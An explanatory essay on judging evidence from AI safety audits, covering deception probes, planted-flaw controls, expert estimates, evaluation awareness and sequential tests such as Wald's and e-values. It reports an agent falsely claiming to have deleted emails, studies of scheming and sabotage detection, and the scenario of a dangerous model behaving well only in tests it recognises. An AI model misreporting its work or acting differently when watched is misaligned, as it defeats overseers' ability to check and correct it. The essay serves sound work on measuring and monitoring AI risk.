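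The researchers then compared how well various tools recovered the hidden rule. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had improved most. Damaged controls can therefore make this tool look worse than it would be on a realistic model, while the traces of narrow training can make a tool look better. An auditor can't assume that a measured hit rate is biased in a particular direction.

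Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted flaw, since nobody knows which kind the flaws in future models will resemble. To use a clean audit as evidence of safety, an inspector could assume the hit rate for the kind that is hardest to detect, but a real flaw might be even harder to detect.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

Deceptive statements are much easier to collect than deceptive models, because one model can produce thousands of statements. Many researchers have used such statements to train probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a score from a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text.

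Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, collected examples from AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. They put the agents under pressure, for instance with a message from an apparent authority or a tool that failed, and compared each agent's report to the user with the record of what it had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of search quota and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model judged each run, and the share it considered deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

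The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model and trained probes on its activations. The probes' area under the ROC curve was 97.9% on 37 runs that contained an explicit false claim and 295 that did not, but their hit rate depended heavily on the cutoff.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The 56.8% hit rate is per run and the 2% false-alarm rate is per turn, so dividing them, which gives 28, doesn't produce a likelihood ratio. A run in the benchmark lasts 16 turns on average. If false alarms occurred independently at each turn, about 28% of honest runs would contain at least one, and the likelihood ratio for a flagged run would be only about 2.

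The area under the curve shows that the false alarms must be more concentrated than that. An area of 97.9% means an honest run outscores a deceptive one in only 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% cutoff, 43.2% of deceptive runs score too low for an alarm. If more than 4.9% of honest runs scored above the cutoff, they would outscore those deceptive runs in more than 2.1% of all pairs. The false-alarm rate per run is therefore at most 4.9%, and the likelihood ratio of a flagged run is at least about 12.

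That estimate holds only for runs like these. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt earlier probes, including three that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, and tested them on new material. They had language models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or as someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. One of the Goldowsky-Dill probes, trained on the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions, separated true answers from false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 86%. When both kinds of answer followed the same flat-earther instruction, the area fell to 44%, which is worse than guessing. The area for another of the three, trained on stories about characters with a reason to lie, fell from 94% to 82%.

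The probes seem to have learned partly to recognise obedience. Models usually tell the truth when they follow instructions, so truth and obedience usually occur together in the training examples. The researchers separated the two with questions whose correct answer broke a formatting instruction and whose wrong answer followed it. On these questions, the areas for the same two probes were 17% and 39%. A high score could therefore have a likelihood ratio well above 1 in one setting and below 1 in another. A new probe, trained on examples that separate truth from obedience, scored about 98% on both arrangements of the flat-earther test, although von Klinski and colleagues expect other confounders to remain.

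### Disputed labels

All these figures assume the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system deliberately causes a false belief to achieve a goal.

Smith and colleagues give three reasons why apparent deception may not be real deception. First, it may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Second, the model may be playing a part. In the role of a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions for itself, as an author would. Third, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini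 was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

Labels that mix different behaviours can badly distort a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 80% of the examples labelled "deceptive" are role-play and the rest are strategic deception, and that a detector flags 95% of the role-play but only 10% of the strategic deception. Its measured hit rate is 78%. If it also flags 1% of honest statements, the absence of an alarm appears to have a likelihood ratio of 0.22/0.99, or about 0.22. For strategic deception the ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence against it. An alarm is still fairly strong evidence of strategic deception, but its ratio is 10 instead of 78.

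Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem and found each useful but insufficient. A model's written reasoning sometimes states an intention to deceive, which is enough to label the example deceptive, but selecting examples this way misses deception that the model doesn't put into words. Planted flaws raise the same questions about what the model believes and intends. Zhang and colleagues avoid those questions by labelling any materially misleading report as deceptive, whatever the agent intended. Their labels are easier to check, but the resulting likelihood ratio is for misleading reports, not scheming.

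### Scores that rank well but are poorly calibrated

A detector that outputs a probability seems to save the inspector some work. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that responds to questions with calibrated probabilities instead of text. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases it gives a 30% probability of failure are failures. The tests used 44 sets of examples from small models, covering ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and power seeking.

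Jev ranked the examples well. With one general question per set and no training on the sets, its median area under the ROC curve was 88.6%. Its probabilities also looked accurate when the researchers pooled all the sets, differing from the actual frequencies by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Within a typical set, however, the gap was 16.8 points, compared with the 7.4 points that chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated detector.

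Errors in opposite directions can cancel when sets are pooled. If failures make up 20% of one set and 60% of another of the same size, a detector whose predicted probability of failure averages 40% on both matches the pooled failure rate but is off by 20 points on each set. Jev's average probability differed from the actual failure rate by a median of 12.5 points.

Converting a probability into a likelihood ratio requires dividing out the prior, as in Elkan's correction. A stated 30% probability of failure implies a ratio of 0.43 if Jev's implicit prior is 50%, but 3.9 if it is 10%, so the same output would be evidence of safety in the first case and of danger in the second. Guo and colleagues tried a standard method that infers the correct prior from the scores alone, but it made Jev's decisions worse.

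Choosing a new cutoff with just ten labelled examples from the intended setting improved Jev's typical performance, but slightly worsened its results on the sets with the most trustworthy labels. Some labels were also wrong. In one test of flattery, the official label recorded whether the answer was incorrect, not whether the model had moved towards the user's opinion. Giving Jev the right answer raised its area under the ROC curve from 54% to 94% on the official label, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a label for moving towards the user's opinion.

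### From a score to a likelihood ratio

An inspector with enough labelled cases can treat the output as a score rather than a probability. For each range of scores, he divides the share of dangerous cases that fall in it by the share of safe cases that do. The following figures are invented.

| Score | Share of dangerous cases | Share of safe cases | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |
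| 0.25 to 0.5 | 15% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30% | 8% | 3.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 45% | 2% | 22.5 |

If the detector raises an alarm for scores above 0.5, its hit rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 7.5. This ratio is an average over all scores above 0.5. A score of 0.6 has a ratio of only 3.75, and a score of 0.9 has a ratio of 22.5.

The inspector should use the likelihood ratio for everything he knows. If he sees only a red light, that ratio is 7.5. If he sees a score of 0.6, it is 3.75, and with a β* of 5 he should leave the system in service despite the alarm. Narrower score ranges are more precise but contain fewer cases, so their ratios are less certain. A few dozen controls are often enough to estimate only the ratio for an alarm.

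### Twenty controls and sixty ordinary models

Suppose a test flags 18 of 20 positive controls and none of 60 ordinary models. The measured hit rate is 90% and the measured false-alarm rate is zero, so the estimated likelihood ratio of a flag is infinite. If that estimate were correct, one flag would prove a model dangerous, however low the prior was. But a test with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would also flag none of 60 safe models about 30% of the time.

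One common remedy is to add half a case to each count, which gives a ratio of about 107. Adding a whole case instead gives about 53, so the result depends mainly on how much is added.

It is more defensible to ask how small the ratio could be. If the true false-alarm rate is F, the probability of no flags in 60 independent trials is (1 − F)⁶⁰. This falls to 2.5% when F is about 6.0%, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result. Kaur uses the same reasoning about zero counts, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. For the hit rate, the corresponding lower limit is the value at which 18 or more successes in 20 would have a probability of 2.5%, and this is about 68.3%. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold together at least 95% of the time. The lower bound on the ratio is therefore

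Λ of a flag ≥ 0.683 / 0.060 ≈ 11

The same limits give an upper bound for a system the test does not flag:

Λ of no flag ≤ (1 − 0.683) / (1 − 0.060) ≈ 0.34

The inspector's β* of 0.49 is between these bounds, so he can follow the test without knowing its exact error rates. A colleague with a β* of 50 could not yet act on a flag.

More controls would raise the lower bound by less than half, even with a perfect hit rate. More ordinary models would help much more. With the same 20 controls, the inspector would need about 540 ordinary models and no false alarms to show that a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 100.

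The bounds allow only for chance and assume independent cases. If the 20 controls came from five training recipes, they might carry only as much information as eight independent ones. With seven of eight flagged, the lower limit for the hit rate falls to 47%, and the lower bound on a flag's likelihood ratio falls to about 8. Treutlein's auditor was right about all three saboteurs and both benign models, but the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.35. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly one time in 32. Taylor and colleagues likewise say that their ten models are too few to estimate detection rates.

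No statistical bound accounts for the difference between controls and real dangers. If the test catches far fewer real dangers than controls, the absence of a flag may be too weak as evidence to justify leaving a system in service.

### Incidents and expert estimates

Real incidents don't raise the doubts that planted flaws do, but there are few serious ones. Qian points out that a well-run system stops producing labelled catastrophes because it passes dangerous tasks to someone else before they go wrong. Developers must then learn from history, simulations or the failures of other systems.

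Known incidents also tend to be the ones that were easiest to detect. Suppose an AI company's products cause 100 incidents and its monitor flags 50 of them. Users independently notice 20 of the 100, including 10 that the monitor flagged. The company then knows about 60 incidents, and because the monitor flagged 50 of them, its hit rate appears to be 83%. The users' 20 reports give the correct rate of 50%, but only because users were equally likely to notice flagged and unflagged incidents.

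Even a few misses can show that an assessment is less sensitive than hoped. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and inferred that other, similar behaviour might remain undetected. These misses are a reason to doubt that the hit rate is very high, though they don't provide an estimate of it.

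Where there are no counts, a company can ask experts to estimate the two halves of the ratio. The most useful questions are how many out of 100 models with this specific danger would pass this audit, and how many out of 100 acceptable models would. If the experts agree that 95 acceptable models would pass, the inspector should release a passing model as long as fewer than about 47 dangerous ones would pass. Two experts who put the number of dangerous models that would pass at five and 30 therefore support the same decision, even though their estimates differ by a factor of six.

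An expert's overall probability is harder to use, because combining it with a different prior requires knowing the expert's own prior. Treutlein's auditor put the probability that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the probability for each benign model below 50%. If he started from even odds, the 97% figure implies a likelihood ratio of at least 32. If he started from a prior of 2%, it implies a ratio of at least 1,580.

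A company can also use positive controls to learn how far to trust an expert. It could mix flawed and ordinary models into the expert's routine work and record how often the expert's verdicts were right, as airports do when they test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Medical researchers often have two imperfect tests and no reference standard. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that the error rates can sometimes be estimated from how often the tests agree. The method requires two groups of cases, with the condition more common in one than in the other.

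The six unknowns are the hit rate and false-alarm rate of each of the two tests, and the proportion of dangerous cases in each of the two groups. Within a group, every case falls into one of four categories, depending on which tests flag it. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers. The two groups together provide six, which is enough to solve for the unknowns.

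Suppose an inspector applies two tests to two batches of 2,000 systems.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the system | 121 | 454 |
| Only test 1 flags it | 219 | 306 |
| Only test 2 flags it | 109 | 166 |
| Neither test flags it | 1,551 | 1,074 |

In the first batch, test 1 flags 340 systems and test 2 flags 230. If the tests were independent, both would flag about 39 of the same systems, but they both flag 121. The method assumes that all of this extra agreement arises because each test is more likely to flag a dangerous system. Combining the agreement with the differences between the batches gives one sensible solution, in which 10% of the first batch and 40% of the second are dangerous. Test 1 has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and test 2 has rates of 70% and 5%. Swapping the dangerous and safe systems gives a second solution, so the inspector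 must also assume that each test flags dangerous systems more often than safe ones.

The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both batches and the tests' errors to be independent given a system's true state. The second assumption is doubtful for AI systems. Two tests may use similar prompts or rely on the same language model to judge the answers, so they can misclassify the same system for the same reason.

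The table is also compatible with a much worse situation. Suppose that 20% of the systems in the first batch and 80% in the second are dangerous, but half of the dangerous systems behave like safe ones on both tests. The other half make up 10% and 40% of the batches, so the expected counts are the same as before. But Test 1's hit rate is 45% instead of 80%, and the likelihood ratio of passing it is 0.61 instead of 0.22. The method measures only how well the tests detect dangerous systems that don't hide, and it counts the rest as safe.

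Larger batches would not reveal the mistake, because both explanations predict the same table. Statisticians can model shared errors by adding more tests, but they must assume something about how the tests depend on each other. A few positive controls that are hard for both tests would be more informative.

### When models suspect a test

Models may share errors because they can often recognise a test. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the prompts from a well-known honesty test and asked whether the models would expect to see such prompts in real use. All but one of the models judged most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the test prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. The questions may have made the model more suspicious.

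The UK AI Security Institute studied four models working as simulated research assistants at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how readily the models distinguished tests from real use and how well they could do it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't show that it behaves differently in the test. The rate of suspicion in tests should also be compared with the rate in real use. If a model were equally suspicious in both, it could not use its suspicion to distinguish tests from real use, and the test might still predict its behaviour well.

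A harmful model might recognise tests and behave well only in them. Suppose an acceptable model behaves well in 95% of tests, while a dangerous model behaves well in 95% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. The last column shows how many good results in a row the inspector would need before releasing the model, if recognition were independent from one test to the next.

| Tests a dangerous model recognises | Λ of good behaviour | Λ of bad behaviour | Good results needed for β* = 0.49 |
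|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 16 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 12.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 8.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 96% | 0.97 | 1.6 | 23 |

As recognition becomes more common, both ratios move towards 1. At a recognition rate of 96%, one good result is almost no evidence, and even bad behaviour is only weak evidence, because most of it could be the ordinary mistakes of an acceptable model.

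The figure of 23 is probably too optimistic, because a model that recognises one test in a series is likely to recognise the others. If a dangerous model has a 96% chance of recognising the whole series and a 4% chance of recognising none of it, no number of good results can bring the likelihood ratio below 0.96. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, that policy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

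A better estimate would require testing positive controls under conditions they find more and less realistic, and measuring how much their behaviour changes. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness more deeply. Until someone measures its effect on models known to be dangerous, the inspector has to choose a row of the table by judgment, and his decision to release the model can depend on that choice.

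## Accumulating evidence with Wald's sequential test

So far the inspector has chosen the number of tests before running any of them. That can waste effort, because a few early results are sometimes enough to decide. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain made this complaint about ordnance trials, in which an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was plainly better or worse. Abraham Wald took up the problem and developed the sequential probability ratio test, which recalculates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops as soon as the ratio is high enough to act or low enough not to.

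### The two boundaries

If observations are independent, the likelihood ratio of a whole series is the product of the separate ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The test starts with a sum of zero and adds ln Λ for each new observation. The inspector acts if the sum reaches an upper boundary, decides not to act if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise keeps testing.

Wald derived the boundaries from the miss rate and false-alarm rate that the tester is willing to accept. Consider every series of results that ends with Λ at or above the upper boundary. Each is at least that many times as probable when danger is present as when it is absent. Adding them all up gives

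1 − miss rate ≥ upper boundary × false-alarm rate

The same argument for the series that end at the lower boundary gives

miss rate ≤ lower boundary × (1 − false-alarm rate)

If Λ landed exactly on a boundary every time, both lines would be equations. Treating them as equations gives Wald's approximate boundaries:

**upper boundary = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate**

**lower boundary = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)**

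Suppose a dangerous system causes harm in 1% of tests, an acceptable system does so in 0.1%, and the inspector wants both error rates to be 5%. The boundaries for the likelihood ratio are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, or ±2.94 in natural logarithms. A harm is ten times as probable from a dangerous system, so it adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the log-likelihood ratio. A clean test adds ln(0.99/0.999), or about −0.009. The next table shows the corresponding counts.

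| Harms so far | Withdraw if clean tests so far number at most | Leave in service once clean tests reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 326 |
| 1 | – | 580 |
| 2 | 183 | 835 |
| 3 | 437 | 1,089 |

A system with no harms passes after 326 tests. One harm is never enough to withdraw it, but two harms close together near the start are enough.

Each harm adds a large step to the sum, so the sum usually overshoots the upper boundary. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore only about 2.3%, while the miss rate is about 5.1%, slightly above its target. An inspector who needs a firm guarantee can use the bounds in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes. The false-alarm rate is at most 1 divided by the upper boundary, and the miss rate is at most the lower boundary. Setting the boundaries at 20 and 1/20 therefore keeps both rates at or below 5%, and raises the clean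 run from 326 tests to 332.

### How many tests it takes

Wald proved that the expected final sum equals the expected number of tests multiplied by the expected change per test. For a dangerous system, the average change is 0.01 × 2.30 − 0.99 × 0.009, or about +0.0141. For an acceptable one, it is about −0.0067. If the sum stopped exactly on a boundary and both error rates were 5%, its expected final value would be 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65 for a dangerous system and −2.65 for an acceptable one. Dividing these values by the average change per test gives an average length of 188 tests for a dangerous system and 393 for an acceptable one.

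The overshoot makes these figures too low. The next table adds a direct calculation and compares it with the smallest fixed-size test that keeps both error rates at or below 5%. That test runs 628 trials and withdraws the system if it produces three or more harms.

| | Average tests, acceptable system | Average tests, dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test, by the approximate formula | 393 | 188 |
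| Wald's test, calculated directly | 415 | 249 |
| Fixed-size test | 628 | 628 |
| Fixed-size test, stopped at the third harm | 624 | 294 |

The comparison is fair because the fixed-size test has nearly the same error rates (2.6% false alarms and 5.0% misses). Wald's test saves about a third of the trials on acceptable systems and 60% on dangerous ones. Much of the saving on dangerous systems comes from stopping once the answer is known, which a tester with a fixed plan could also do. An individual run can still take more than 628 trials. For example, a system that causes harm only on trials 200 and 500 would need 837.

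People can also manage with fewer observations when they choose when to stop. In Swets and Birdsall's *Deferred decision in human signal detection* (1967), two groups of three students listened for a faint tone in noise. They could hear up to ten intervals, all with the tone or all without it, and answer whenever they liked. They lost one point for each interval, and gained 30 for a right answer or lost 30 for a wrong one. One group, trained to answer yes or no, reached a d′ of about 2.8 after an average of 4.1 intervals, while a test with a fixed number of intervals would have needed about 10. The other group, which had practised rating how likely the tone was, reached the same d′ after 3.2 intervals instead of about 5.5. The second group probably needed fewer intervals because a rating keeps some of the evidence in each interval that a yes or no discards.

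### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with miss and false-alarm rates as low as those of a given sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whether danger is present or absent. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", because one might expect that a test could finish sooner in one state by taking longer in the other.

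The theorem requires independent observations, all from the same distribution, and exactly two candidate distributions, both known. It also applies only to averages. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* reports savings of 50% or more in many cases, but these are also averages, so a tester with a hard limit on the number of trials may prefer a fixed plan.

### When another test is worth its cost

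Wald's test takes the error rates as given. But the inspector cares about errors because of the losses they cause, and testing adds losses of its own. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) considered someone who at each stage can either stop and choose an action or accept a further loss to make another observation. With two possible states, two actions and a constant loss per observation, the rule with the lowest expected loss sets two limits on the posterior probability of danger. The inspector should withdraw the system above the upper limit, leave it in service below the lower limit, and keep testing in between.

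When the probability of a signal is near 0% or 100%, even perfect information would save less than one test costs. Information is most valuable at the cost cutoff, C_FA/(C_FA + C_M), where the two actions are equally good. If testing is worthwhile at any probability, it is worthwhile there, so the region of continued testing surrounds the cutoff. If testing can continue indefinitely, the limits of this region stay constant, because past spending can't be recovered and only the current probability matters. If there is a maximum number of tests, the limits should move closer together as it approaches, and those of Swets and Birdsall's students roughly did.

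Since the posterior odds depend on the prior and Λ, setting two limits on the posterior also sets two boundaries on Λ. The best rule is therefore one of Wald's tests, with boundaries determined by the prior and the costs.

The next table gives the limits for the 1% and 0.1% harm rates when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The unit of loss is one false alarm.

| Cost of one test | Leave in service below | Withdraw above |
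|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.35% | 2.7% |
| 0.005 | 0.60% | 1.2% |
| 0.0089 or more | 0.99% | 0.99% |

At these costs a single harm justifies withdrawal, which makes the lower limit easy to find. One more test has a price, *k*. It has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm if the system is acceptable and a 1% chance of preventing a miss if it is dangerous. At the lower limit these balance:

*k* + (1 − *p*) × 0.001 × 1 = *p* × 0.01 × 100

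When *k* is 0.0025, *p* is 0.35%. The upper limit is the probability at which withdrawing the system immediately has the same expected loss as testing it until the probability falls to the lower limit.

The region closes when a test costs more than the expected loss it can remove at the cutoff, where both actions have an expected loss of 0.99. A single test lowers this loss by 0.99 × (1% − 0.1%), or 0.0089. If one test costs more than that, a longer series isn't worthwhile either, because *n* tests separate the two states at most *n* times as well as one test and cost *n* times as much. The two limits then meet at 0.99%, and the rule reduces to comparing Λ with β* using the evidence already collected.

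The inspector's prior of 2% lies inside the region when each test adds 0.0025 to his loss. He should withdraw the system at the first harm and leave it in service after 195 tests without one. His expected loss, including the tests, is 0.89 per system, compared with 0.98 if he withdraws every system untested. The test with 5% error rates makes far fewer errors but averages more than 400 trials, which brings his expected loss to about 1.15. Unless each trial added much less to his loss, he would do better not to test at all than to use it.

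### Assumptions that AI evidence can break

Repeating prompts makes a sequential test less reliable than it appears, just as it does a fixed test. Suppose the inspector runs each prompt ten times and the model gives the same answer every time. He counts 326 clean tests after 33 prompts. A dangerous system gets through 33 prompts without harm 72% of the time, so his miss rate is 72%, not the 5% he believes it to be. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's inequalities for the error rates still hold for dependent observations if the tester uses the correct likelihood ratio for the whole series. The formulas for the test's average length do not hold in that case.

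A real system may also have a harm rate between the two hypotheses. At 0.3% the test averages about 540 trials, more than at either 0.1% or 1%, and ends in withdrawal about 27% of the time. This isn't a fault in the test, since the inspector never specified how to treat a rate of 0.3%, but the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem no longer applies. In some problems the sequential test takes longer on average at these rates than a fixed-size one. Gary Lorden's remedy is to run two tests at once, each comparing one of the original rates with a third rate between them. One test can only reject the low rate, the other can only reject the high rate, and the first to finish determines the action. With a well-chosen third rate, this comes close to minimising the largest average number of trials across all possible harm rates.

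Developers often change a model while others are still testing it. Suppose a system passes 200 tests and then an update makes it dangerous. If the inspector carries the sum over, the new version needs only 126 more clean tests, and its chance of staying in service is about 32% instead of 5%. He should restart the sum after any update that could affect the harm, unless he has evidence that the old results still apply.

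Waiting can itself do harm. If a dangerous system stays in use during the test, it causes an average of about 2.5 harms before the test stops. That may be tolerable for rude answers but not for serious cyberattacks. Each further observation then does more harm if the system is dangerous, so the expected loss from waiting rises with the evidence of danger, and the upper limit should be lower. If the company withholds the system until the test ends, the delay mainly causes a loss when the system is acceptable, so the expected loss from waiting falls as evidence of danger accumulates. These differences change only the best boundaries, and the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem still applies. Among tests with the same error rates, Wald's test has the shortest average length in both states, so it also has the lowest expected loss from waiting, even if that loss is greater in one state.

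### E-values and stopping at any time

Testers often look at results early, run out of money or decide to collect more data. With an ordinary test, this raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose a tester tests the hypothesis of a 0.1% harm rate at the 5% level but checks after every trial. She would raise an alarm at one harm within 51 trials, two within 355 or three within 818. If the harm rate is 0.1%, each of these events has at most a 5% chance of happening, but the chance that at least one of them happens within 628 trials is about 9%, and it keeps growing with more trials.

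E-values avoid this problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, which here is that danger is absent. One can think of it as the payout from a one-unit bet that is fair, or worse than fair, if there is no danger. The likelihood ratio is an e-value. In the example, the bet pays 10 after a harm and 0.991 after a clean test, so the average payout for an acceptable system is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1.

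The tester reinvests her winnings in each new bet, which multiplies the e-values together. A gambler who makes only fair bets is unlikely ever to become rich, and Ville's inequality (1939) puts a bound on the probability. If there is no danger, the probability that the running product *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check the product as often as she likes, stop for any reason or extend the test, and an alarm at 20 still has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) proposes monitoring trials this way, with checks at arbitrary times against a fixed threshold, but warns that regulators may not know the method.

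The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the dangerous harm rate. If the true rate is 0.3% instead of 1%, the bet is a poor one and may never pay off, but the limit still holds. It also holds for every acceptable rate below 0.1%, because the average payout is then less than 1.

To certify safety, the tester can make the opposite bet, using 1/Λ, whose average is at most 1 for any harm rate of 1% or more. Making both bets and stopping when either reaches 20 is the same as Wald's test with boundaries of 20 and 1/20. E-values also let the tester use bets that aren't likelihood ratios, and stop between the boundaries without weakening the guarantee.

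This freedom reduces power, the chance of catching a danger within a given number of trials. Within 628 trials, the product reaches 20 for 91% of dangerous systems, while the fixed-size test catches 95%. Methods that assume less can need far more samples. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin of error that holds at every sample size at once, and stops sampling when a model's violation rate is clearly above or below a limit. By its formula, certifying a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes about 32,300 clean samples, because the margin is no narrower for rare events than for common ones. If the sample size is fixed in advance, 299 clean samples give the same assurance.

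Dependence also matters when combining e-values. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that multiplying e-values from separate sources requires independence, whereas a weighted average is valid however the sources are related. Suppose three sets of tests, all graded by the same language model, give e-values of 2, 5 and 50. Their product is 500, but their average is 19, just below the threshold of 20 for an alarm at the 5% level. If the grader's mistakes could affect all three, only the average is safe to use.

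Alarms are meaningless when the "no danger" hypothesis describes ordinary data badly. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied sequential methods to real streams of forecasts, and one type of detector raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor raises an alarm on clean data alongside any theoretical guarantee.

### Sequential tests of language models

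*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents. A developer wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time after a change or has fallen to 80%. They accept a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The test averages about 54 trials in either case by the standard formulas, roughly half of what a fixed-size test needs. The paper's example gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from its formulas.

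The UK AI Security Institute's *optstop* software, which Pilditch designed and describes in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), instead ends a test when the estimated success rate is precise enough, whatever that rate is. In nine trial evaluations of about 200 questions, each asked ten times, it would have removed between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

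Stopping once an estimate is precise enough is reasonable for comparing models, but it can work poorly for detecting danger. In these evaluations the software stopped when the interval around the estimate was narrower than five percentage points, which is far too wide to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. To reduce the risk of stopping before a rare event appears, Pilditch's software requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated rate is below 1%. The nine evaluations didn't test this safeguard because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

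An e-value test can also detect whether an update has changed a model. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave the old and new versions the same prompts and scored how toxic the answers were. A small neural network learned from earlier batches how to bet on the difference in toxicity in the next batch. The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, within 2,000 samples. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm less than 5% of the time. After an alarm, the inspector would know to restart his own test, although a change in toxicity isn't necessarily dangerous.

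*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors an agent while it works. It uses a verifier, a model that scores each step the agent takes, and converts the series of scores into a likelihood ratio for whether the task will end in failure. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the methods performed as follows.

| Rule for stopping the agent | Failures caught | Successful runs stopped |
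|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own probability | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score, with a threshold set on labelled runs | 36% | 12% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, with a threshold set on labelled runs | 78% | 31% |

The first rule exceeds the limit, and the second is too conservative. The third stays within the limit and catches more than twice as many failures as the second. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping the agent early with this method kept 86% of its original accuracy while generating 84% as much text. The benefit is modest, since the company loses nearly as large a share of accuracy as it saves in computing.

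Sadhuka and colleagues don't rely on Ville's threshold, because they have to estimate the likelihood ratios and a product of estimates may not be a true e-value. When they tried a version of that threshold, the false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted limit on two of three sets of problems. Setting the threshold from labelled runs fixes this. With their settings, the method then needs at least 116 successful runs before it can raise any alarm under a 5% limit, and 765 under a 1% limit.

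A fixed threshold can do nearly as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of this sequential method with a rule that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed level. On mathematics problems, the simple rule caught a similar share of wrong answers and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. The version of the sequential method that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models tested. Sadhuka and colleagues found their method faster than its rivals, but the two studies measure speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late can look slower than one that misses them.

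The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. With about 30% false alarms allowed, monitors caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers when they used a separate model trained to check mathematical steps, and about half when they used the answering model's confidence in its own words. On red-team conversations, monitors that used a general-purpose safety classifier caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks. On another set of harmful exchanges, monitors that used a classifier trained for that set caught nearly all.
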